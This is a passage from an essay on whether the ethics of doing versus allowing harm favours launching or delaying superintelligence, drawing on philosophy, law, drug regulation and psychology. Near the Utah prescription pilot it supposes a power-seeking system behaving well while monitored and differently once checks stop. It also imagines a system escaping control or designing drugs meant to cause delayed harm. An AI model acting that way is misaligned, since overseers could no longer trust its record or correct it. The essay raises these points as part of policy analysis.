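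The conflict between young and old mostly disappears if success is as valuable as Bostrom assumes. With 1,400 years to gain, someone with 60 years left benefits at any risk below about 96%, and someone with ten years left at any risk below about 99%. The young and the old therefore need to know both how dangerous a launch would be and whether it would bring radical life extension or just better medicine.

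Now suppose success still adds 20 years, but the risk is only 15%. Everyone with less than about 113 years left would gain, which includes practically everybody. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who believe in the constraint shouldn't conclude from this that nobody could object. They use a version of Kamm's self-driving ambulance, which runs over a pedestrian if this will save more patients on board. If everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, buying the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, but it still seems wrong.

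Unruh agrees, explaining that compensating someone for a harm doesn't stop it from being a harm. A company whose product causes one kind of cancer can't defend itself by showing that the product prevents another kind equally often. Similarly, the ambulance makes people more likely to die in a traffic accident, even though it also makes them more likely to reach a hospital. But if a town bought an ordinary ambulance and trained its drivers well enough to prevent as many accidents as the new vehicle would cause, the constraint wouldn't count against the purchase.

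On this view, a company can offset the danger from its superintelligence by making the system safer, but not by curing heart disease. It is hard to say, though, when two harms are of the same kind. A supporter of the launch might say that early death is the harm in both cases, and that the launch makes it less likely. Consent avoids this problem, because a patient can agree to exchange one danger for another even if the two differ in kind.

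### A lottery that kills some people for certain

Bostrom notes that we can also read the risk in his model as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader of the paper pointed out that the go/no-go model then gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought that nearly everyone would find the certain killing reprehensible, but that the gamble is worse if we care even slightly about future generations. The certain killing would leave 240 million of eight billion people alive, and they could have descendants, while no one could if everyone died.

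Bostrom repeated that the model doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable. He also distinguished the lottery from letting technological progress continue, and pointed out that the lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal results, which matters to some egalitarians.

The reader answered that the same problem affects Bostrom's more complicated models. The reader calculated that in one of them, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date still leaves a 32% risk that everyone dies. About 2.6 billion people would die in the matching lottery.

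Bostrom is right that the lottery's results are more unequal, but this hardly counts in favor of the gamble, since if the gamble fails, people's results are equal only because everyone is dead.

The certainty that some people will die can't be the main thing wrong with the lottery, either. Suppose a hundred people with a few weeks to live all choose to take a drug that will cure 68 of them and kill 32. Few people would call this a massacre. In one of Unruh's examples, an official orders vaccinations during an outbreak, knowing that a few of the vials carry the disease and that there is no time to test them. Unruh thinks this is permissible, even though it will almost certainly sicken some people who would have stayed healthy.

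The lottery is horrifying because its victims would lose decades of life without having agreed to take part. Most people would be in the same position in a launch with a 32% risk. The reader's comparison is therefore a good reason to object to the launch, although the objection would be much weaker if everyone were close to death and had accepted the danger.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if we consider the distant effects of our actions, the constraint against doing harm would require us to do almost nothing. They think this conclusion is absurd and gives us a reason to doubt the ideas that lead to it. Nye reached a similar result in 2014 by appealing to chaos theory, but MacAskill and Mogensen consider that appeal unnecessary.

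Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which person comes to exist. A single trip has a significant chance of changing a conception in this way. The resulting person will drive, have children and affect other people's lives. Over the centuries, the trip may lead to a great many fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent about as many others.

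MacAskill and Mogensen use a pair of magic dice to show why the good and bad effects don't cancel out. Rolling the dice will earn you a dollar and will either save a life or kill someone, with roughly equal chances. Someone who believes in the constraint against doing harm wouldn't roll, because a chance of saving one person doesn't make up for an equal chance of killing another. Driving to the supermarket seems to be a similar gamble, with groceries instead of a dollar. If you sit still at home, some people who might have lived will also die, but you will probably only have allowed their deaths. So it seems that you should sit still.

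MacAskill and Mogensen argue that you can do harm even when somebody else makes the choice that leads to it. In their example, an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator is the one who chooses to murder civilians. You can also do harm through a long and mysterious chain of events. If a magician's box contains millions of hidden mechanisms, and you know that pressing the button on top will kill a woman in the front row, you kill her by pressing it.

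If the argument were sound, it would count against banning or testing superintelligence as well as launching it. A senator who drives to the Capitol to vote for a ban delays traffic and changes who will exist, and so does a researcher who goes to work to test a system. The argument therefore doesn't favor people who want to hold back superintelligence, even though waiting sounds passive. Complying with it would mean staying at home and doing as little as possible.

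The 2021 version of *The Paralysis Argument* recommends accepting a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term. The chance to improve the distant future would then give us a strong enough reason to act. Accepting this duty could change the case for waiting far more than the paralysis argument itself does. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could in theory be best if we count future people and the delays make extinction less likely. But an argument based on this duty would rely mainly on the size of the future, and much less on the difference between doing and allowing harm.

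### Risks that an action doesn't increase

Unruh offers a way to keep the constraint without becoming paralyzed, but first rejects two other solutions. She argues that we can't exempt distant harms on the grounds that nobody can predict them. We can't predict who will die because of a trip to the supermarket, but we can predict that somebody probably will. Someone who poured an unknown chemical into a well, knowing it would eventually become poisonous, couldn't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know when it would happen or what the poison would do. The permission to impose small risks doesn't solve the problem either, because our everyday actions will almost certainly lead to serious harm eventually.

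Her solution depends on ex ante risk, each person's chance of harm as judged in advance. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a bridge over a motorway, where it will probably fall on a car. This endangers drivers, and the constraint clearly counts against it. Now suppose there is already a rock on the rail, and Ann replaces it with another that is equally likely to fall. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. If it kills someone, Ann will have done harm, but she won't have made any driver more likely to die.

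Unruh thinks that driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. For any particular person living 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. The reason against doing harm is therefore much weaker, and not strong enough to rule out the trip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Unruh's later paper argues that doing harm is harder to justify only when it does not increase anyone's risk. This looks like a slip, since it would reverse the argument in her thesis.

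One objection is that Ann still kills somebody who would otherwise have lived. Unruh replies that we should judge whether an act is forbidden by its risks at the time, and use the actual results to decide who owes compensation. If two people speed equally dangerously and only one causes an accident, that driver owes the victim more, but both had equally good reason to slow down. This seems right for speeding, and it explains why a launch that happened to cause no harm could still have been wrong.

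Launching a dangerous superintelligence is like putting a rock on an empty rail, because it makes people now alive more likely to die in a catastrophe. Unruh's reply therefore doesn't excuse developers who launch one. A company that doesn't launch leaves people's existing risks unchanged. Its employees also affect who will exist in the distant future, but so would a launch. Nobody can predict which effects would be worse, so both sides can leave them out of the argument.

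Supporters of a ban can't treat the deaths of patients in the same way. If a superintelligence would probably have cured cancer, a ban makes people more likely to die of cancer than they would otherwise have been. That effect is foreseeable, even if nobody can name the patients. Unruh's argument means that the government has to justify the added risk. It doesn't settle whether the government does harm or merely allows it, which depends on how we classify preventing a rescue.

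Her reply may be too generous to a company that expects a rival to launch an equally dangerous system anyway. The company could say that, like Ann with the replacement rock, it isn't increasing anyone's risk. The arms trader in MacAskill and Mogensen's example could say the same, since the dictator will buy weapons from a competitor if the trader refuses. But selling them still seems wrong.

Unruh suggests that we judge such cases harshly partly because we can rarely be sure that the victim would have died anyway. If you shoot someone whom another gunman was about to shoot, you remove any chance that they might have escaped. Similarly, a company that launches first removes any chance that its rival might have found the flaw in its own system, lost its funding or obeyed a new law. If several companies use one another as an excuse, each may believe that its own launch makes no difference, even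 though everyone would be safer if none of them launched.

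## Can governments and regulators rely on the distinction?

Only a government could make every company racing to build superintelligence stop at once. Whether officials stop the race or let it continue, people may die as a result, and officials will be tempted to say that the government merely allowed those deaths. The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that a government can never use this excuse.

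### The argument that a state always acts

*Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2006) uses the death penalty as its example, starting from a study estimating that each execution in the United States deters about 18 murders. A state that believed this and still refused to execute murderers might say that it had killed nobody and had only failed to prevent some killings.

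To show what is wrong with this reply, Sunstein and Vermeule imagine officials choosing between two packages of policies. Package A contains prison sentences and programs to prevent reoffending, and Package B adds capital punishment. The state must have some policy on murder, so officials who pick Package A are acting just as much as those who pick Package B, even if they only leave old laws in force. Sunstein and Vermeule compare them to a monarch who writes the laws on homicide and self-defense, then claims a private person's freedom not to "intervene" when her subjects kill one another. She doesn't have that freedom, because she set the rules under which the killings happen.

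On this view, a legislature can't stay neutral about superintelligence. If it passes no law, it leaves companies with a legal right to launch, just as a court that rejects a homeowner's claim against a polluting factory gives the factory a right to pollute. So a government can't say it had nothing to do with the patients' deaths if it bans superintelligence, or with a catastrophe if it passes no law.

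Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that the reasons the distinction might matter for private people lose their force for officials. Private people who injure others usually have worse characters than those who fail to help. A general duty to help would also take away much of a person's freedom, and courts could hardly examine everything that everyone failed to do. But a governor asked to act against domestic violence can't object that this would interfere with their private life.

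Those who reject the distinction admit that doing so only begins the analysis. Some workers will predictably die building a large highway, and officials still have to decide whether the road is worth those deaths.

The figure of 18 murders has not held up. Sunstein and Vermeule assumed it only for the sake of argument, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that studies of the death penalty's effect on murder rates should not influence policy. Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning could still be valid, but anyone who had acted on it in 2006 would have executed people because of an untrustworthy number. Forecasts of the lives that superintelligence would save rest on much less data. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that some doubt about the evidence is no reason to ignore a serious chance of saving many people. That's true, but it applies equally to evidence that a launch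 could kill many people.

### Acting is not the same as doing harm

In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule that a government cannot avoid acting, but thinks they have attacked the wrong distinction. Philosophers who object to killing mostly care about the difference between doing and allowing harm, which still applies even if the government acts either way.

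Adam Hosein develops this reply in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*. Both packages require the state to do a great deal, but only Package B requires it to kill prisoners. Fewer people would have died under Package B, but Foot's driver could also have saved five people by running over one, and a driver who refuses has not killed the five.

Lee adds that the argument would count too many deaths as killings. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and a later study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a government kills people whenever a different policy would have saved them, Congress killed all 12,545. That seems wrong, though Congress should still have to explain why faster travel was worth so many lives.

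Hosein's other reply is less useful to a government that bans superintelligence. He points out that when the state fails to deter a murder, the murderer's own choice comes between the state's policy and the death. Nobody chooses to give a patient cancer, so no other person can take most of the blame. The government would have to rely on Foot's simpler point, that the government did not start the disease.

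The reply helps a government that merely failed to pass a law before a company launched a disastrous system, because the company's decision came between the government's inaction and the harm. It helps much less if the government licensed the launch. Hosein says that failing to prohibit something is not enough to count as authorizing it, but a license plainly is an authorization.

### Does a stronger duty to protect change the balance?

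Sunstein and Vermeule's argument can support two claims. One is that a state has stronger duties to protect people than a private person has. The other is that, for a state, letting someone die is as bad as killing them. The first is hard to deny, since people pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection, but it doesn't establish the second.

Hosein explains why with the example of a bodyguard. A bodyguard who stands by while someone punches the client has failed in a special duty, but so has a bodyguard who punches the client. A duty to protect people therefore adds to both the reasons not to harm them and the reasons to help them. Hosein concludes that the balance between the two stays the same.

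This doesn't follow, because the two duties needn't grow by the same amount. An ordinary swimmer has a limited duty to rescue strangers and a very strong duty not to drown them. Becoming a lifeguard makes the duty to rescue much stronger, but the duty not to drown people is already so strong that it can hardly grow. So the gap between the two duties narrows, but it doesn't close, since a lifeguard still may not drown one swimmer to save two others.

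An example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, which Hosein quotes, suggests that doing harm is still worse than allowing it even when the duty to protect is as strong as it can be. A father poisons his son for the insurance money. The mother, who had nothing to do with the poisoning, has an antidote but withholds it for the same reason. Moore thinks both are guilty of murder, but the father is worse.

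Lee is less confident that the distinction will decide such cases. He imagines a prison guard who offers to free five children if a prisoner called Sophie shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but if they are her own, Lee thinks her duty to protect them may outweigh the duty not to kill. He does not conclude that it does, because a father plainly must not kill a stranger to get organs for his five children.

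A launch would also endanger people to whom the government has no special duty. Hosein argues that you can't acquire a right to harm a stranger by promising to protect somebody else, because you had no right to bargain with the stranger's body. So if the United States launched a superintelligence to save American patients, its duty to them would not help justify the risk to the roughly 95% of the world's people who live elsewhere.

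A ban on superintelligence could stop some people from protecting themselves. Governments often impose such limits, as when they forbid a mother to take her child back by force from an abusive father who has custody. Hosein thinks these rules are fair because everyone is safer when the state enforces people's rights. A ban could be fair for the same reason, but only if it makes each person safer. It probably doesn't do that for someone with a month to live whom a launch might save. A government that imposes a ban therefore has a special reason to help such people in other ways, for example by giving them earlier access to experimental treatments.

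### Intention and punishment

Carol Steiker, a Harvard law professor who opposes the death penalty, accepts that governments have special moral duties. But in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005), she argues that failing to deter a murder still isn't equivalent to carrying out an execution. An executioner kills on purpose, whereas a state that punishes murder too lightly acts, at most, recklessly or knowing that some people will die. Executions are also punishments, so they can be unjust by being disproportionate, unequal or degrading.

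Steiker also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule can't explain why a state shouldn't punish a murderer's innocent relatives if that would deter enough murders. *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly objects that their reasoning would let the state commit any injustice that promised to prevent more injustice.

Steiker's reply does little to defend officials who hold back superintelligence. She objects that Sunstein and Vermeule took an idea that suits civil regulation and applied it to criminal punishment, but deciding whether a company may launch a machine is civil regulation. Intention doesn't distinguish a launch from a ban either, since nobody means to kill anyone by either one.

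David Enoch, one of the philosophers who defended constraints in the case of the two skiers, argued in 2007 that states shouldn't give the difference between intending and foreseeing harm any weight of its own. A private person may care about avoiding personal wrongdoing, but an official who lets more citizens die for that reason has misunderstood the job.

If Enoch is right, officials who foresee that a ban will cost lives can't excuse themselves by saying they never wanted anyone to die. But his argument is about intention, and it doesn't remove the constraint against doing harm. Quinn's reason for that constraint is that people's bodies belong to them, which is true whatever an official intends.

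### What the law requires

In most common-law countries, a stranger who watches someone drown has no legal duty to help, however easy it would be. Someone who created the danger may have such a duty. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room without putting it out. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson.

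Another exception covers people who have taken on the care of someone. In *R v Stone and Dobinson* (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter convictions of a couple who took in a sick relative and failed to get her proper help as she grew worse and died.

American constitutional law holds the government to much the same standard as a private person. Levinson writes in *Personal Morality and Political Justice* that constitutional law seldom faults the state for failing to prevent harm. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that a county had not violated a boy's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father. Social workers had received repeated warnings, and the father beat the boy until he had severe brain damage. The Court did recognize a duty to protect people in state custody, which resembles the common-law exception for someone who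 takes charge of another person.

Sunstein and Vermeule think courts are reluctant to go further largely because judges have limited ability to enforce such duties. If so, we can learn little from the ruling about what the government morally owed the boy. Levinson thinks we should ask more of states than of people, because people need room for their own projects and families and states don't.

If one company had the only working superintelligence, its monopoly would not create a legal duty to use it, just as being the only strong swimmer on a beach does not create a legal duty to rescue someone who is drowning. The exception for creating a danger would apply if somebody had used the company's earlier product to make a virus and the new system could find a cure. The exception for taking charge would apply if the system was already treating patients.

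If the company had released nothing, the most promising exception would cover people who start a rescue and leave the victim worse off, perhaps because other rescuers have gone home. This might apply to a company that told health ministries its system would soon cure Alzheimer's disease, leading them to close their own research programs. Without such a promise, legislators would have to create a new duty. French law already punishes people who fail to help someone in danger when they could do so without risk to themselves or others, so it would excuse a company that had good reason to think its system might kill people.

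Patients have also tried to use the law on rescue against a government. American tort law can make people liable for deliberately stopping someone from giving necessary aid. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a group representing terminally ill patients appealed to this rule to claim a constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of testing. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because nobody had yet shown that the drugs were safe or effective. A court would probably say the same about an untested superintelligence.

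### The two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades. They can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, or delay one that would have saved lives.

Thalidomide is the best-known example of the first error. Companies in dozens of countries sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations because their mothers had taken it. The United States mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was not satisfied with the manufacturer's evidence.

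At the time, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept asking for more data, which restarted the clock, until reports of the malformations arrived from Europe. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and companies have since needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug.

Under the old rule, the FDA let a harmful drug through by staying silent and held back a good one by acting. The new rule reversed this. It would be odd if this change alone made the FDA less responsible for delays and more responsible for harmful drugs, since each mistake would endanger the same patients under either rule.

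Delay can kill people too, though it's hard to say how many. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal organs, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use mid-decade. The benefit might have been real, but a count of deaths caused by the delay would have left out the people it protected from these side effects.

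In 1985 the policy analyst Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that American delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, and that stricter American rules prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or at most 10,000. Both ends of the wide range for deaths from delay depend on how quickly doctors would have prescribed the drugs and how well the drugs would have worked outside trials. Because he compared the FDA with other regulators, we can't use his figures to estimate what would happen without any approval process.

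In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster decisions were worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

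These figures were estimates, not counts of people who lived or died. Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of selling the drugs sooner and converted it into years of life at $100,000 each. But sales are a poor guide to health, since a company can sell a lot of a drug that works no better than an old one. The figure of 56,000 was meant as an extreme upper limit.

If we take these estimates at face value, whether faster approval was a good idea depends on how much weight we give to doing harm. If a year lost to a harmful drug counts the same as a year lost to delay, it clearly was. If a year lost to a harmful drug counts ten times as much, the harm could have been equivalent to 560,000 years lost to delay, and the reform might have been a mistake even on the highest estimate of its benefits, though few people think it was.

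That doesn't show that the constraint against doing harm has little force for governments, because the companies made the drugs, doctors prescribed them, and patients could refuse them. Regulators can also allow patients with different diseases to take different risks. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat argued in 2019 that regulators should accept a more than 20% chance of approving an ineffective drug for advanced pancreatic cancer, instead of the usual limit of 2.5%, because those patients have so little to lose. A regulator can't limit the launch of a superintelligence to people who are dying.

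### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Driverless cars raise the same question about timing. In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND used a model to compare 500 scenarios for how people might adopt the cars and how quickly the cars might improve. In some, companies could sell the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. In others, companies had to wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

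Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that selling the vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of RAND's scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term. Early sales could save thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30. In some scenarios, RAND found that waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

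Self-driving cars sold early would still kill people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a US official who put American road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. If self-driving cars that were 10% safer had replaced every human driver that year, about 3,500 fewer people would have died. But nearly 31,700 people would still have died, some of them in crashes that a human driver would have avoided. This might be acceptable on Unruh's account of risk, because nearly everyone's chance of dying on the road would fall and the new danger would be of the same kind as the old one.

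RAND's forecast hasn't had a proper test, because no country has replaced its drivers with cars that were only slightly safer. Companies started with small taxi fleets in a few cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. Waymo employees led that study, and the cars mostly drove on familiar city streets. California suspended the permits of a competitor, Cruise, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. About 39,000 people died on American roads that year.

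So the companies roughly followed the cautious policy, and if RAND was right, some people died because of it. But Cruise's experience suggests the model may have underestimated the risk that one bad crash delays a whole company's work. Early sales also did better in the model because cars that get on the road sooner have more experience to learn from. Developers can learn from a crash that kills one person, but they may not be able to learn from a superintelligence's failure, because it could kill everyone.

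### Approving AI in medicine, and AI in general

Waiting is much harder to justify when a trial has already shown that a tool works. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms.

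For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, doctors using the AI tool would find about 67 more cases at screening. A health service that waits another year to introduce it can't call the downside of waiting speculative, though it can argue that finding a cancer doesn't always save a life. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance.

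Where the evidence is weaker, regulators can let a system start with easy work under close supervision. Utah began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the decisions after the system makes them, and later they check a weekly sample.

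This is a sensible way to learn about acne prescriptions, because an early mistake might give someone a rash and the doctors would probably notice. It would be much less reassuring with a superintelligence, because a system seeking more power would have good reason to behave well for the first 500 patients. Its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do once people stopped checking.

Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a bill for AI in general that is closer to the 1962 drug law. His MONITOR Act, which is not law, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's survey of the bills in Congress. The government would then be authorizing each release, so it could no longer say that it had merely failed to stop a dangerous one. It would also be holding back every safe model until it gave approval. Since officials tend to fear visible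 mistakes, a law like this should also make them report what people lose because of their delays.

### A bad drug can be withdrawn

Drug regulators can tolerate some mistakes because they can correct them. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, then withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This was a terrible failure, but the harm largely stopped once patients stopped taking Vioxx, and people who never took it were not at risk.

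A superintelligence that had escaped human control might be impossible to withdraw, and it could kill people who had never used it. Deaths from delay can't be undone either, but officials who have waited too long can still approve the system. This difference gives a government a reason for caution that Sunstein and Vermeule could accept, because it depends on the consequences of each policy and not on whether the government causes harm or allows it.

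It is also a reason to treat different uses of a superintelligence differently. A regulator might let a confined system design cancer drugs but refuse to give it control of laboratories or factories. Each drug would go through ordinary trials, and doctors could stop using any that proved harmful. Patients would get some of the benefit sooner, though more slowly than if the system ran the laboratories itself. The plan would work only if the confinement held and people could detect a drug that the system had designed to cause harm years later.

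## Is the preference for allowing harm a bias?

Regulators tend to worry more about harm they cause by acting than about harm they allow by waiting, and most people seem to share this preference to some degree. Many psychologists consider it a mistake, which is why they call it omission bias. If they are right, part of the moral case for delaying superintelligence rests on an error of judgment.

### The tennis player and the salad dressing

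In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who is about to face a much better opponent, Ivan. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ivan gets a stomach ache either way, and John wins.

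Of the students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, the wrong driver is fined for a car accident because a witness either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Here 68% thought keeping quiet was less bad than lying. Students who saw a difference put it at about 28 points out of 100 on average.

People who judged the act worse might have suspected that John wanted to hurt Ivan more when he spoke up. So Spranca and colleagues wrote new versions in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it, and the witness is about to lie when the police make the mistake on their own. Of 35 people who agreed that the intention was the same in at least one story, 12 still thought the act was worse, and none thought the omission was worse. So some people do care about the difference between acting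 and omitting for its own sake. The other 23 thought the two were equally bad, as Rachels did about the man who watches his cousin drown and the man who drowns him.

Quinn could accept all these results, because neither John nor the witness has a justification for what they do. He claims that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which leaves open whether an unjustified act is worse than an unjustified omission.

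Two further experiments gave people a good reason to act. In the first, a mechanic could switch a runaway train from a track with three workers to a track with two. Of the 32 people who gave usable answers, only four thought leaving the train alone was at least as good as switching it. Foot would agree with the majority, since she thinks we may redirect a danger that already exists.

In the other experiment, 48 people rated treating and not treating an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would stop the infection but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Most people preferred the treatment, and only 13% of the comparisons favored doing nothing. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the two percentages, only 2% favored the treatment, now the riskier option. People were therefore more likely to favor the riskier option when it meant doing nothing, but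 they usually favored the safer one.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans. Each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. People still judged the act more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45 to 0.47). With a difference that size, someone who read about the act would give a harsher rating than someone who read about the omission about 63% of the time.

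Yeung, Yay and Feldman found a similar average in a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples (g = 0.45), with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the 2020 replication, people also thought that John and the witness intended the harm more when they acted. Some of the harsher judgments may therefore be a reasonable response to beliefs about motives.

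None of this shows that the preference is a mistake. Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that they assume there is no moral difference between acts and omissions in their stories, relying on philosophers such as Bennett and Peter Singer. They define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps us from achieving our goals. If one of your goals is to avoid killing people, refusing to kill one person to save two doesn't keep you from achieving it.

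### Vaccines

The best evidence that people sometimes make a real mistake comes from a vaccination study by Ritov and Baron (1990). *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that participants imagined their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. The participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept.

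If an unvaccinated child has a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying, a parent who only wanted the child to live should accept any vaccine with a lower death rate. Most people set a limit well below nine in 10,000. Among these reluctant people, the average limit was about five, and some would accept no risk. A parent with a limit of five would refuse a vaccine that killed six children in 10,000, leaving the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000 instead.

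The constraint against doing harm gives this parent little support. Its purpose is to stop us from sacrificing one person for another, but here the same child faces both dangers, and a parent is entitled to decide for the child. Similarly, a dying patient who wanted to live as long as possible would be mistaken to refuse a treatment designed by a superintelligence only because the treatment might kill her, when her disease was more likely to.

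It would be different if the treatment endangered somebody else. When Ritov and Baron told people that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway, their reluctance fell sharply. So part of their worry was about killing children who would otherwise have lived. That worry makes little sense for a parent who can't tell which group their child belongs to, but more sense for an official choosing for thousands of children. It is also much like Kamm's reason for giving extra protection to people who would have lived without our help.

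In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), Connolly and Reb question whether the vaccine studies show omission bias at all. According to Jamison and colleagues, critics of the studies argue that asking people whether they would vaccinate would be more accurate than making them balance tiny probabilities, and that some people may refuse to consider any option that could kill a child.

*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) reports a study of real decisions, based on 200 surveys mailed to subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who showed omission bias in imaginary cases also tended to resist the real vaccine. But readers of a magazine that debates vaccines are not typical, and parents who had already refused the vaccine may have given answers that fit that decision.

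Omission bias is a preference for not acting, even when inaction will let things change. In *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron described situations that would change unless somebody acted, and people still preferred not to act. So omission bias won't always favor delaying superintelligence. If a law required officials to approve a launch, the bias would incline them to withhold approval. If the law instead allowed the launch unless officials blocked it, the same bias would incline them to let it go ahead. The danger to the public would be the same under both laws, so at least one of these inclinations must be misleading.

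### Is it only loss aversion?

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some read that the first plan would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 72% of them chose the first plan.

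Others read that 400 people would die for certain under the first plan, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first plan, although the plans were the same as before.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. When an outcome is described as saving 200 of 600 people, readers compare it with all 600 dying, so each survivor seems like a gain. When the same outcome is described as 400 deaths, they compare it with everyone living, so each death seems like a loss.

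The philosophers Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have used results like this to cast doubt on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. People we kill seem to lose something, while people we fail to save seem only to miss a gain. If loss aversion is the whole reason killing seems worse, that judgment comes from the same habit that makes people contradict themselves about the 600 patients.

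This is a serious worry in the debate over superintelligence, because each side's wording can make the effect of a ban sound like a loss or a missed gain. Opponents can say that a ban "takes away" 1,000 years of life, while supporters can say that it leaves patients as they are.

But nobody in the disease study had to consider killing anyone. Both plans were ways of fighting the disease, so the results show that wording can change people's attitude to risk, which isn't the same as their attitude to killing. The effect of wording on moral judgments also seems to be fairly small. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. An effect of that size could change some people's minds,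 but it hardly explains why nearly everyone refuses to push a stranger into a river.

Kamm replies with a case in which everyone at risk has a healthy life to lose. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town, and you are driving five healthy people to a hospital for anti-venom. You can get there in time only by running over another healthy person who is blocking the road. Running over that person still seems wrong.

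This is a good reply if losses are measured against what people have now. Baron and Ritov's own results also count against that version of the theory. They asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended up with the same profit, one by keeping some shares and the other by switching, when the opposite choice would have earned more. About 68% thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. The figure was also 68% when both investors had lost money, so the difference between acting and not acting was no greater for losses than for gains. (These students were judging regret, though, and not right and wrong.)

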